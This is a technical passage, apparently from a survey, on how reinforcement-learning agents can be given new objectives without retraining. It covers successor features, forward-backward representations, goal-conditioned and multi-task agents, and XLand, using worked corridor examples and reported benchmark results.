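To find a better policy than the old one, Barreto and colleagues keep several policies, each trained on a different reward, with successor features for each. In every state, the agent calculates the value of each action under each policy and takes the action with the highest value overall. This is generalised policy improvement:

π(s) = the action a that maximises max [ w · ψᵢ(s, a) ]

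where the inner maximum is over the stored policies i. If the estimated values are exact, the new policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. If each estimate can be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and errors of up to 0.01, the new policy could be worse than the best old one by at most 0.2.

In the corridor, one feature is 1 when the agent reaches cell 1, and the other is 1 when it reaches cell 5. The agent has learned to go right for reward A and left for reward B. A new reward gives 0.9 for reaching cell 1 and 1 for reaching cell 5, so w is (0.9, 1). The table shows the value of taking each step and then following one of the old policies.

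| Step | Then always right | Then always left |
|---|---|---|
| Left from cell 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right from cell 2 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Left from cell 3 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| Right from cell 3 | 0.9 | 0.656 |

The agent steps left from cell 2 and right from cell 3, earning 0.9 from either cell. One old policy always goes right, which would earn only 0.81 from cell 2, and the other always goes left, which would earn only 0.81 from cell 3. The combined policy is optimal for the new reward, even though the agent has never trained on it.

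Now suppose the reward is 1 each time the agent enters cell 3. The best policy is to step out of the cell and back in forever, which has a value of about 4.74 starting from cell 3. But the features record only arrivals at the two ends, where the new reward is 0, so the best-fitting weights are both 0. Every action has an estimated value of 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

The same two old policies would be enough if the features recorded visits to all five cells. In cell 4, the agent would value stepping left at 1 and stepping right at 0, and in cell 2 it would value them the other way round. It would therefore keep returning to cell 3 and earn the full 4.74, even though neither old policy ever reverses direction.

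### How far the guarantees reach

Barreto and colleagues also limit how much the combined policy can lose compared with the best possible one. If the estimates are exact, the loss is at most

2 φₘₐₓ d / (1 − γ)

where φₘₐₓ is the largest size of the feature list and d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent has trained on. In the corridor example, the nearest weights are those of reward A, at a distance of 0.9, so the loss could be up to 18. The actual loss was 0, and no policy there can earn more than 1. The bound is useful mainly because it shrinks as the new objective gets closer to an old one.

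The follow-up *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantee is possible even when the features cannot express the new reward exactly. Amatya, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games*, help explain why by proving that if two rewards never differ by more than δ on any step, the values of any policy under them differ by at most δ / (1 − γ). The error is therefore small when the features almost capture the new reward. For the reward in cell 3, δ is 1 and the limit is 10, which is more than any policy can earn, so the guarantee is of no use there.

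The early experiments used rewards that suited the features. In one, an agent moved through four rooms collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. The rewards for three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, with each change setting a new task. Over 250 tasks, successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies without successor features. The agent also did well when it learned its features from the first 20 tasks, so designers do not always have to supply them.

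In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues combined successor features with a deep Q-network to control a two-jointed arm. They defined 12 target positions and trained the agent on four. Its performance on the other eight improved during training, although it had no policies specifically for them. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had to anticipate the eight test objectives and build them into the features.

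### Learning features for any reward

Forward-backward representations try to remove the need to anticipate. The agent explores without a task reward, as Plan2Explore does, but it learns a whole family of policies in advance and does not have to train a new one when a reward arrives. Each policy has its own label z, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Two networks, F and B, predict where each policy leads:

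discounted visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

The left side is how often the agent will visit state s′, counting later visits for less, if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. F represents the future from the agent's present situation, B represents the state it might reach, and ρ(s′) is how common that state is in the training data. As in the corridor, the value of an action is the sum of these visits times the rewards r(s′). Since F does not depend on s′, it can move outside the sum:

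Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · [ average of r(s′) B(s′) over the training data ]

The bracketed average is a list of numbers, the same length as z, that contains all the information about the reward that the agent needs. Training makes policy z choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. An engineer can therefore compute the average for a new reward and give it to the agent as z to get a policy for that reward immediately. To make the agent reach a particular state, the engineer uses that state's B as z.

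Training resembles that of a deep Q-network, except that the networks predict visits instead of rewards. The algorithm picks labels at random, compares F · B at one step with the discounted prediction at the next, and raises the prediction for the state that followed. Meanwhile, it improves each policy according to the current F.

With unlimited features and data that cover every state, this method could produce the best policy for any reward, but real networks have limited features and data. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes calculating z as a linear regression of the reward onto the learned features. Any part of the reward that the features cannot express is lost, just as the reward for entering cell 3 was lost in the corridor. Unlike in the corridor, training chooses the features here, so it may be hard to tell in advance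 which rewards they cannot express.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, show that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers in each list as there are combinations of state and action. The corridor has ten such combinations, but a robot with continuous movements has infinitely many. With any shorter list, the error in the predicted optimal values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. A bigger network with the same length of list would not remove this error.

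Training can also go wrong because F depends on the policies and the policies depend on F. The usual proof that repeated Bellman updates settle on the right answer therefore does not apply, and whether the method converges reliably is an open question. In a toy environment with three states, it still had noticeable errors after 100,000 updates. Zheng and colleagues suggest a simpler version that predicts only where the behaviour in the training data leads, then improves on that behaviour once for each reward. This raised the average score on unseen rewards from 246 to 645 for a simulated four-legged robot, but the score for a two-legged walker fell slightly, from 400 to 379. A single round of improvement may not be enough when the best behaviour is very different from that in the data.

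### Humanoids that accept a reward as a prompt

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta Motivo, the most thorough test of forward-backward representations on a complicated body. Meta Motivo controls a simulated humanoid with 69 action values and took 30 million steps to train. Random exploration would seldom make such a body do anything useful, so the researchers added about 29 hours of human motion capture. A second network learns to tell the agent's movements from the human ones, and the agent earns a higher score for movements that look human. Meta Motivo was therefore not trained end to end from a reward alone.

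After training Meta Motivo, Tirinzoni and colleagues gave it 45 reward functions for behaviours such as jumping, moving in a given direction and holding parts of the body at certain heights. They compared it with specialist agents, each trained from scratch on one reward with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control. Meta Motivo's average score was 61% of the specialists', and a larger version with 288 million parameters reached 72%. Each specialist used 30 million training steps, for a total of 1.35 billion, while Meta Motivo used 30 million in total.

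A planner that used the exact simulator also scored lower than the specialists, at 179 compared with 250. The standard Meta Motivo scored 152 and the larger version 180. The planner needed at least 30 minutes for an episode of 300 steps, while Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds, mostly to compute the rewards of stored states.

The score may understate how well the agent carried out its objectives. Fifty people watched clips and judged that Meta Motivo and the specialists performed the intended behaviour about equally often. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of comparisons and the specialists more natural in 4%. A specialist can earn extra reward by moving in ways that no person would, while Meta Motivo's training discourages this. Some of the 39% shortfall is therefore probably due to moving naturally, and the comparison cannot separate this from the effect of covering many objectives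 with one network. The agent did worst on movements unlike those in the motion data, for example when a reward required it to move along the ground.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied the method to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained in simulation while varying the robot's mass, the friction and other physical details, so that the policies would still work on the hardware. The robot then walked at a certain speed, raised its arms, sat and crouched when given rewards for doing so. Because z is an average weighted by the reward, adding two rewards adds their labels, apart from a rescaling. The researchers used this to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised.

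This robustness reduced performance, mostly on reward tasks. In simulation, the version for the real robot scored about 26% lower on these tasks than an idealised version that had full information and unvarying physics, compared with 2% lower when copying a motion and 11% lower when reaching a pose. Li and colleagues partly blame their sparse rewards, which leave little room for error. They also suspect the calculation of z, which uses a random sample of stored states. For one of the rewards they examined, a few of these samples led to very poor behaviour, so an agent can have a suitable policy but be given the wrong z for it.

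None of these agents could pursue an objective involving an object, because their observations did not include one. *I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a box's position and the robot's contact with it to the state, and trained on recordings of people handling boxes as well as ordinary movement. With the same weights, a simulated G1 moved a box to its target in 94.3% of trials by carrying it, 75.0% by pushing it and 70.0% by kicking it. When the researchers knocked the robot over halfway through carrying, it succeeded in 89.3% of trials. A rival system that followed planned movements succeeded in 92.7% of trials without disturbances, but in only 1.3% after a fall.

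These results show flexible behaviour more clearly than an ability to take on unfamiliar objectives. The training data already included carrying, pushing and kicking, and the researchers divided each task into phases, such as approaching, lifting and lowering, and designed a reward for each one. The carrying trials went beyond the data in one respect, because none of the recordings showed a box moving from one height to another. Han and colleagues compared their agent with three earlier systems, one of which could only carry boxes and succeeded in 37.7% of trials. But unlike Tirinzoni and colleagues, they did not train a new specialist for each reward, so it is hard to judge how much performance the agent loses by being versatile.

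### What happens with little experience

Forward-backward representations did much worse when Nauman and colleagues allowed only 500,000 steps of interaction. They compared several methods on ten tasks for a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. One method used universal successor features, in which a single network takes the reward weights as input and so covers many policies. The table gives the average score over training, first on the original objectives and then on the alternatives.

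| Method | Walker | Dog | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one reward | 790 / 240 | 420 / 162 | 99 / 48 |
| Relabelled rewards, acting under the original | 828 / 633 | 441 / 324 | 154 / 130 |
| Relabelled rewards, acting under all of them | 807 / 797 | 238 / 230 | 138 / 136 |
| Universal successor features | 635 / 588 | 48 / 49 | 3 / 4 |
| Forward-backward, own experience only | 81 / 84 | 18 / 18 | 2 / 2 |
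| Forward-backward, given the relabelling agent's experience | 642 / 392 | 95 / 80 | 6 / 5 |

With the dog and the humanoid, universal successor features and forward-backward representations did about as badly on the original objectives as on the alternatives. They had not learned to control these bodies at all, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a competent agent of either kind could change its objective. The walker results are more informative. When it learned from the relabelling agent's experience, the forward-backward agent scored 642 on the original objectives but only 392 on the alternatives, probably because that experience came from an agent pursuing the original objectives.

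The comparison also puts forward-backward methods at a disadvantage because they normally learn from much larger and more varied sets of experience collected without a reward. Meta Motivo had 60 times as many steps, plus the motion capture. The relabelling agents were trained for a known family of rewards, while the forward-backward agents had to be trained for any reward. If a new objective required the walker to hold one foot in the air, and no reward component measured the height of its foot, there would be no way to give the relabelling agent this objective. The forward-backward agent could still compute a label for it from stored states, although with so little training it would probably not have a good policy for that label.

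## Goal-conditioned and multi-task agents

Giving an agent a reward function as an input extends the older, simpler idea of telling it what state to reach. The agent's flexibility depends on which goals the input can express and which of those it has been trained on.

### How a goal becomes an input

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes how Schaul and colleagues generalised the value function in 2015. Their universal value function approximators take the goal, g, as an input alongside the state. With the action included, the function is Q(s, a, g), and it satisfies a separate Bellman equation for each goal:

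Q(s, a, g) = E[ r(g) + γ max Q(s′, a′, g) ]

Here r(g) is the reward under goal g, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The goal stays fixed throughout an episode, so the same g appears on both sides.

In the corridor, a single network of this kind could hold the values for both rewards. If the agent is in cell 3 and the goal is cell 5, stepping right is worth 0.9 and stepping left 0.729. If an engineer changes the goal to cell 1, the two values swap and the agent steps left.

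The agent still acts from stored values and does no planning, so it must already have learned useful values for the goal it receives. It can't practise every goal, but the network may generalise between similar ones. An agent that has learned to reach points on either side of a doorway might also reach the doorway itself. This is more likely if goals are given as coordinates, which are similar for neighbouring places, than if each place has an arbitrary code number.

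### Learning from a failed attempt

An agent that receives a reward only for reaching its goal may never reach it, and so learn nothing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of bits, each 0 or 1. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. Its reward is 0 when the row matches the target and −1 otherwise. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent will almost never receive a reward other than −1.

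Their solution is to store each attempt twice, once with its original goal and once with a goal that the agent actually achieved. Suppose the agent starts at 0000, has the goal 0011, and makes three flips:

| Row before | Bit flipped | Row after | Reward for goal 0011 | Reward for goal 1101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Second | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 0100 | Fourth | 0101 | −1 | −1 |
| 0101 | First | 1101 | −1 | 0 |

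The attempt failed to reach 0011, but it ended at 1101, so it can be relabelled as a successful attempt to reach 1101. If γ is 0.9 and the episode ends at the goal, the three flips have values of −1.9, −1 and 0 under the new goal. The relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. For example, flipping the first bit of 0101 gives 1101 whatever the goal is.

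A deep Q-network could solve the problem with up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Fifty bits allow more than a quadrillion targets, so the agent must have succeeded at many goals it had never encountered. Generalising is relatively easy in this problem, however, because each bit can be handled separately. Andrychowicz and colleagues also used the method to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to chosen positions, and the policies worked on a physical robot without fine-tuning.

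Hindsight relabelling requires each goal to be a yes-or-no test of a state, and it requires a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. The test doesn't have to cover the whole state, so a goal can specify where a box should be and leave the position of the arm open. Relabelling reward weights, as described earlier, has neither requirement, but the designers have to record each component of the reward.

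Many practical goals are conditions that many different states can satisfy. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) defines 512 such goals in Craftax, including collecting wood, standing next to a certain creature and reaching a given dungeon level. Craftax generates a new world for every episode, so asking the agent to return to an exact earlier state would make little sense.

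An agent can learn about many goals from a single step in Craftax, so Matthews and colleagues built a network that outputs values for all 512 goals at once and updated all of these values after every step. This was only 34% slower than learning about one goal per step, whereas relabelling each step with every goal was 264 times slower than their method. The network did well on hard goals but sometimes worse on easy ones, probably because it had to divide its capacity among all the goals. Adding a second network that took the current goal as an input fixed this.

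These agents were tested on goals from their training set, so their success shows that they can pursue many goals but doesn't show that they can take on new ones. The first network would need an additional output before it could be given a new goal.

### New combinations of familiar behaviour

A better test is to give the agent a goal that requires it to combine pieces of behaviour it has only seen separately. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this that covers mazes, robot manipulation and drawing. The agents learn offline, only from recordings of earlier behaviour, and their weights stay frozen when they are tested on goals.

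One set of maze recordings contains long trips between random places. Another contains only trips of at most four cells, so an agent may have to combine as many as eight of them to reach a test goal. Park and colleagues compared six methods, and the table below gives the success rates of two of them with a simulated four-legged robot. Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates where the recorded behaviour tends to lead. HIQL, a hierarchical method, estimates the value of the best behaviour and uses one policy to choose nearby subgoals and another to reach them.

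| Maze | Contrastive, long trips | HIQL, long trips | Contrastive, short trips | HIQL, short trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 95% | 96% | 53% | 94% |
| Large | 83% | 91% | 11% | 67% |
| Giant | 16% | 65% | 0% | 2% |

HIQL combined short trips well in the medium maze but almost never succeeded in the giant one. Performance on manipulation tasks also fell as the goals required more steps. The best of the six methods succeeded in 68% of attempts to arrange one cube, 40% with two, 4% with three and none with four.

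Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded actions, has particular trouble combining recorded behaviours in new ways. Its goal-conditioned version usually takes a later state from the same recording as the goal. If one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, the policy never trains on going from A to C. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, addressed this with a model that predicts which states the agent could reach by switching between recorded behaviours. From A, the model can propose C as a goal, and the policy then learns to take the first action towards B when its goal is C.

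Average success rose from 31% to 79% on navigation tasks, from 29% to 56% on tasks with images, and from 13% to 52% on difficult manipulation tasks. The improvement came from training on imagined goals similar to those in the test. The agents still did best on goals covered in training, but covering those goals no longer required complete recorded examples.

Deeper networks can also help agents reach goals farther away than those they trained on. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze with starting points and goals no more than 3 units apart, then tested it on goals up to 6 units away. A network with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away. One with 16 layers had moderate success, and one with 64 sometimes reached the farthest goal.

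In a related maze, the 4-layer network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even when a wall was in the way. The 64-layer network's values followed the route around the wall. Depth therefore seems to have improved what the network learned about the maze as well as its control of the robot.

Depth alone was not enough. When Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on experience gathered by another shallow network, both did badly. They also found little evidence that extra depth helped on OGBench, where agents learn from fixed recordings. This fits the results from Dreamer, whose model could not support running backward when it was trained on experience of running forward.

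### Why distant goals are difficult

An agent may do poorly on a distant goal because it never learned to reach goals that far away, even familiar ones, rather than because it is hard to redirect.

Discounting is one reason. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that receives −1 per step until it reaches its goal. If it is d steps away, the value of moving to a subgoal that is Δ steps closer exceeds the value of its present position by

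γ^(d − Δ) × (1 − γ^Δ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 10, the difference is about 3.9 when the goal is 100 steps away, but only 0.0005 when it is 1,000 steps away. At that distance, a small error in the network's estimates is enough to make the wrong subgoal look better. OGBench's longest tasks take about 1,000 steps for its four-legged robot and about 3,000 for its humanoid.

Treating every ten steps as one raises the difference at 1,000 steps to about 0.37, but makes it hard to distinguish states less than ten steps apart. Dutenhefner and colleagues therefore trained one value network at many time scales, with the scale as an input. On the OGBench tasks they used, its average success rate was 25 percentage points higher than HIQL's and 7 points higher than the best fixed-scale method's.

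Errors also build up because each value estimate depends on the next. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a simulated combination lock where one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. A lock with 4,096 positions requires a chain of about 4,096 updates if each spans one step, but about 64 if each spans 64 steps. The longer updates produced much smaller errors in the value estimates, although both versions fitted their immediate training targets about equally well.

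They then tested whether more data could solve the problem, using up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods solved all four of the hardest OGBench tasks they tested, and all four methods failed completely at arranging eight cubes. Using larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, did not solve the problem either. Methods that shortened the chain of updates or chose subgoals did much better, but none mastered every task.

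Park and colleagues removed test goals that might fall outside the range of the training data, so unfamiliar goals cannot explain these failures. A test that included such goals would add a second difficulty.

### Objectives the goal cannot express

Goals outside the trained range are risky because training doesn't determine how the network should respond to them. A robot arm that has only moved boxes around a table might do something useless when given a goal on a high shelf, even if the arm could reach it. The network that learned to find cheese in mazes sometimes went to edited locations outside the area where the cheese had appeared in training, but not reliably.

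The range of training goals can also determine whether an agent learns at all. Andrychowicz and colleagues could at first teach their robot arm to lift a box to a point in the air only by starting some episodes with the box already in its grip. They later found that the arm could learn without these starts if some of the training goals were on the table.

Other objectives, such as "stay away from X" or "use little energy", concern the whole path and do not correspond to any goal state. An engineer could give the agent a goal far from X, but the fastest route there might pass next to X. Since the agents in OGBench learn to reach each goal in as few steps as possible, their goal input cannot specify a detour.

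Choosing the action with the lowest value for reaching X does not reliably keep the agent away from X, because that value assumes that the agent will go on to pursue X. Suppose the agent can either enter a room two steps from X and stay there, or step onto a conveyor belt that will carry it to X on the tenth step. With a reward of 1 for reaching X and γ at 0.9, the room has a value of 0.9 and the belt 0.39. Choosing the lower value puts the agent on the belt, which takes it to X. Changing the sign of the Hex values failed for the same reason.

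Designers can express some of these objectives as goals by adding information to the state. If the state includes a battery level, the goal can be to reach a place with at least 80% of the charge left. If it includes a record of whether the agent has touched X, the goal can be to arrive with the record showing no contact. But the agent would need to train with these additions, so the designers would have to think of energy or X in advance.

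Matthews and colleagues note that a goal can be any reward function in the general theory of goal-conditioned learning, but their 512 goals are all things to achieve, such as obtaining an item or reaching a place. A list of goals could include "stay away from X", but the agent would have to practise that behaviour or something close to it.

### Training on many tasks at once

Multi-task agents take a label for the task instead of a goal state, so their tasks can have any kind of reward. Meta-World's robot-arm tasks are a common test. When one network learns several tasks at once, the tasks can interfere with each other.

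Suppose a network is learning two tasks, and the first would raise a certain weight by 0.3 while the second would lower it by 0.2. Adding the two updates raises the weight by 0.1, which slows progress on the first task and sets back the second. Differences in reward size make this worse. If one task's rewards are 100 times as large as the other's, its errors can also be about 100 times as large, and so can its updates under a squared loss. The network then mostly learns the task with the larger rewards.

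Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, reduced both problems. They divided the rewards in each task by the highest total reward the agent had achieved on it so far. They also had the value network predict probabilities for a set of value ranges instead of a single number. Training then adjusts each output according to the difference between its predicted and target probabilities. This difference never exceeds 1, so a task with unusually large errors cannot dominate the others as easily.

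Nauman and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the total improvement came from making the value network much larger. Larger value networks had often made performance worse in the past, but here training was kept stable by layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, and by connections that let information skip layers. Conflicts between the tasks' updates became less common as the network grew, perhaps because different tasks could rely on different weights. Single-task performance stopped improving at about 64 million parameters, but multi-task performance was still improving beyond 250 million.

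Each task's label was an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learned along with its weights. Tasks with similar robot bodies ended up with similar embeddings. Using these embeddings worked better than giving each task its own output layer. In the experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, where agents learned one task after another, separate output layers had reduced the harm from earlier training. The best way to separate tasks may therefore depend on whether the agent learns them together or in sequence.

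Nauman and colleagues divided 283 tasks among several agents. One agent learned all 50 Meta-World tasks, another learned 80 tasks with 12 robot bodies, and another learned to manipulate 85 objects with a robotic hand. The multi-task agents generally matched or beat specialists trained on single tasks. On 20 difficult humanoid tasks, one agent matched the best specialists with 40 times fewer updates, though it learned from the combined experience of all 20 tasks and each specialist learned only from its own.

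This result is more encouraging than those of Plan2Explore and Meta Motivo, which usually scored lower than specialists. An agent can be versatile without performing worse when it can practise every task with its real reward.

### Learning a task outside the training set

Meta-World's standard test of generalisation trains an agent on 10 or 45 tasks and tests it on five others. MuZero did badly on such unseen tasks before fine-tuning, partly because it had to infer the task from the rewards. An agent with learned task embeddings has a similar problem, because it has no embedding for an unfamiliar task and an engineer cannot calculate one from the new reward function.

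Nauman and colleagues fine-tuned their multi-task agents on 64 held-out tasks from Meta-World, Atari and other benchmarks. The pretrained agents generally learned with less experience than agents trained from scratch. On 15 robot tasks, they also gave the agents trained from scratch all the stored experience from the multi-task training. The pretrained agents still learned faster, so their weights were more useful than the raw data.

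Humanoid agents trained on nine tasks transferred better to three new tasks than agents trained on three or six, and larger networks transferred better than smaller ones. These results are evidence of weak transfer, meaning that the comparisons do not count the original multi-task training.

In another test, Nauman and colleagues froze the weights of the agent trained on 85 objects and had it manipulate 29 new ones, changing only the embedding. They tried embeddings from the training objects and, using 300 steps of experience, kept the one that worked best. The success rate was over 90%. But the agent was doing the same kind of task with a different object, so this shows adaptation to new dynamics more than to a new objective. Reusing a training embedding also would not help if the new task required behaviour that none of the training tasks had taught.

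Earlier work on Atari relied more on recorded data. In 2022, *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* and a project on offline Q-learning by Kumar and colleagues each trained one network on recordings of about 40 games, then fine-tuned it on games left out of that training and found that the earlier training helped. But the recordings came from agents that had already practised each game, so the networks did not have to discover good play themselves.

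According to *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), most multi-task Atari methods still depend on offline pretraining or fine-tuning. Nauman and colleagues instead trained one agent on 26 games through its own play.

Fine-tuning on a new task may also damage performance on the old ones, and an agent has to keep the skills it is not currently using if it is to remain redirectable. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) takes a world model trained on 70 control tasks and adapts it to ten new ones at once, while trying to preserve its performance on the original 70.

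### Do these agents have only one objective?

One could object that a goal-conditioned agent never changes its objective, because its objective is always to do what the input says. The mathematics supports this. Training maximises a single quantity,

E[ R(s₁, g) + γ R(s₂, g) + γ² R(s₃, g) + … ]

where R(s, g) is the reward in state s under goal g, and the average covers the training goals as well as chance events. Nauman and colleagues make a similar point about task embeddings, which turn many decision problems into one larger problem whose state includes the task.

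To test the objection in the corridor, suppose the agent receives the goal "cell 5" but is now rewarded for reaching cell 1. With its weights frozen, it steps right and gets no reward, just like the original single-goal agent. It has learned to go to the cell named in the input, and it cannot follow a new rule for interpreting that input without further training.

An engineer could avoid this failure by entering "cell 1". In practice, then, it makes little difference whether the agent has one objective or many, as long as there is an input for the desired behaviour and the agent has learned to respond to it. The objection matters when there is no such input. For example, an agent trained on 50 task labels has no label for a fifty-first task.

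Before training an agent that they may later want to redirect, designers have to choose an input that can express the objectives they might want and training goals varied enough for the agent to learn what that input means. A more expressive input does not help if most of its possible values never occur in training, and extensive training on reaching locations will not teach an agent to interpret a request to save energy.

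## XLand and agents trained on very many games

XLand was an attempt to give agents a goal input that could describe many different goals, and enough practice to learn what that input means. DeepMind (2021) wanted agents that could play "a whole universe of games and tasks" instead of learning one game at a time. XLand generates 3D worlds and the games to play in them, so people do not have to design each task. The agents see the world in first person and learn through reinforcement learning, without recordings of human play.

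### How XLand builds a task

The generator makes a world by placing tiles on a grid so that ramps and floors connect, then adding objects and up to three players. The objects come in three colours and four shapes. A 9×9 grid alone allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. Players can carry objects, and each has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or returns an object or player to its starting point.

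A game consists of one goal for each player. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, wrote these goals from about 200 simple relations, such as being near, being on, holding or seeing something, and their opposites. In their tests, a goal has up to three options, and each option has up to three relations that must all be true at once. If a true relation counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the reward at each step is

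r(s) = max over the options [ min over the relations in that option ]

Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent". If the agent holds the purple sphere but is far from the yellow one, the first option is worth 0 because only one of its two relations holds. If the agent also sees the opponent, the second option is worth 1, so the reward is 1. Hide-and-seek needs only one relation per player, because the seeker has to see the opponent and the hider has to stay out of the opponent's sight. With three options of three relations each, there are more than 10¹⁸ goals.

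The agent receives its own goal at every step, but not the other players' goals or its reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, which makes 900 the highest possible score.

One part of the network processes the images without access to the goal, and another part uses the goal to select information from the first part's output. The network also estimates the value of each option separately. In one test, an agent had picked up a black pyramid to put on an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Its value estimate for another option, placing the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and the agent did that instead.

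### Which tasks the agent practises

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before training on a task, the system runs ten episodes with the current agent and ten with random actions. It keeps the task only if the agent seldom gets a high score, the agent reliably beats the random actions, and the random actions do badly. One possible setting rejects any task in which the agent scores more than 450 in any of its ten episodes. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once with different settings and replaced weaker agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones. Removing this task selection in a later stage of training reduced performance by about 65%.

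They trained five generations of agents in this way. At the start of each generation, new agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, which then also served as an opponent or partner. In the first two generations, once an agent had made its goal true, it earned its next reward by making the goal false again, then true, and so on, which encouraged it to interact with its surroundings. An agent trained without this reward or the selection of tasks learned nothing useful.

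Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, made from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

### Results on held-out games

The test set had 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each played with seven sets of other players. Training included none of these tasks. The final agent, with its weights frozen, earned some reward in 95% of these tasks. One of the remaining tasks had a physics bug. The others required things like making an uncooperative opponent hold an object, which a human player could not do either.

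Earning some reward is easy, since one successful step out of 900 is enough, so Stooke and colleagues also compared each score with the best that a set of previously trained agents could guarantee on the same game. The final agent's median score was 112% of this level, and it scored at least 82% on nine games out of ten. After two generations, the corresponding figures had been 79% and 23%. These percentages compare the agent with other agents, so they do not show how close it came to perfect play.

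In another experiment, the goal changed partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent spent 450 steps on one goal and the next 900 on a different one, while the world stayed the same and the other players stood still. Across 500 tasks with one relation each, the agent scored almost exactly as well as it did when the researchers cleared its memory at the moment of the change. An agent already pursuing one objective can therefore switch to another immediately, at least when both are simple and of a familiar kind.

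The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag and hide-and-seek. The agent could play both, although neither was in its training set. In one task it had to reach a pyramid on a high floor with no ramp, a situation the training generator never produced. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. The agent may have been moving things at random and got the slab there by luck, but it did use the slab once it was there.

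The agent failed when it had to build several ramps. It also failed when an object lay across a chasm, because the agent fell in and could not get out. Training had never included a place with no way out. In a third failed task, another player always followed the agent, and the agent had to lead that player onto a particular floor. The relations in these goals were familiar, so the difficulty lay in the worlds and the behaviour needed. None of the 42 tasks tested an objective that the relations could not express.

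### Fine-tuning for half an hour

Stooke and colleagues then fine-tuned the agent separately on some of the hand-written tasks for 100 million steps each, which took about 30 minutes per task. They also trained fresh networks on the same tasks for the same number of steps. The fresh networks averaged 9% of the 900-point maximum, the original agent with its weights frozen averaged 39%, and the fine-tuned agents averaged 77%. Most fresh networks earned no reward. After fine-tuning, the agent could also lead the player following it onto the right floor in an easier version of that task.

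The earlier training clearly helped, but the comparison does not account for how much of it there was. The final generation alone trained for 200 billion steps, enough to train 2,000 fresh networks for 100 million steps each. A fresh network might also do much better with more steps. Its main problem here was probably finding any reward. An agent that can already explore a world and carry objects will sometimes succeed by chance and can then learn from the reward, like the Freeway agents that already moved their chicken up the screen.

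### AdA and learning within a few attempts

The original XLand agent had to act sensibly from the first step of a new task, while its successor, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), could make several attempts and improve between them. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand that change what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a rule might replace them with a purple cube. The environment can hide some or all of these rules, so the agent may have to experiment to find out which objects to combine. A wrong combination can use up an object the agent needs and make the task impossible until the next attempt.

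An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but AdA keeps its memory. AdA also receives its previous reward as an input. Its weights stay frozen during a test, so everything it learns about the task is in its memory.

The corridor shows how a frozen network can learn in this way. Suppose one end gives a reward, but the agent doesn't know which. On its first attempt it goes right and receives nothing. On its second, the network's input includes the memory of that failure, so the agent can go left. If the rewarded end varies during training, training will favour this policy because it collects more reward over several attempts. The same policy would never find a reward for returning to the middle cell, since it has only learned to search the two ends.

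AdA trained on episodes of one to six attempts, for 100 billion steps in the main single-player version. That is more than 400 years of play at its normal speed of 7.5 actions per second. It improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. In one hand-written task, AdA first tried different combinations of objects, then repeated the one that worked and found quicker ways to do it. After eight attempts, it scored almost as well as a version whose weights had been fine-tuned on the test tasks.

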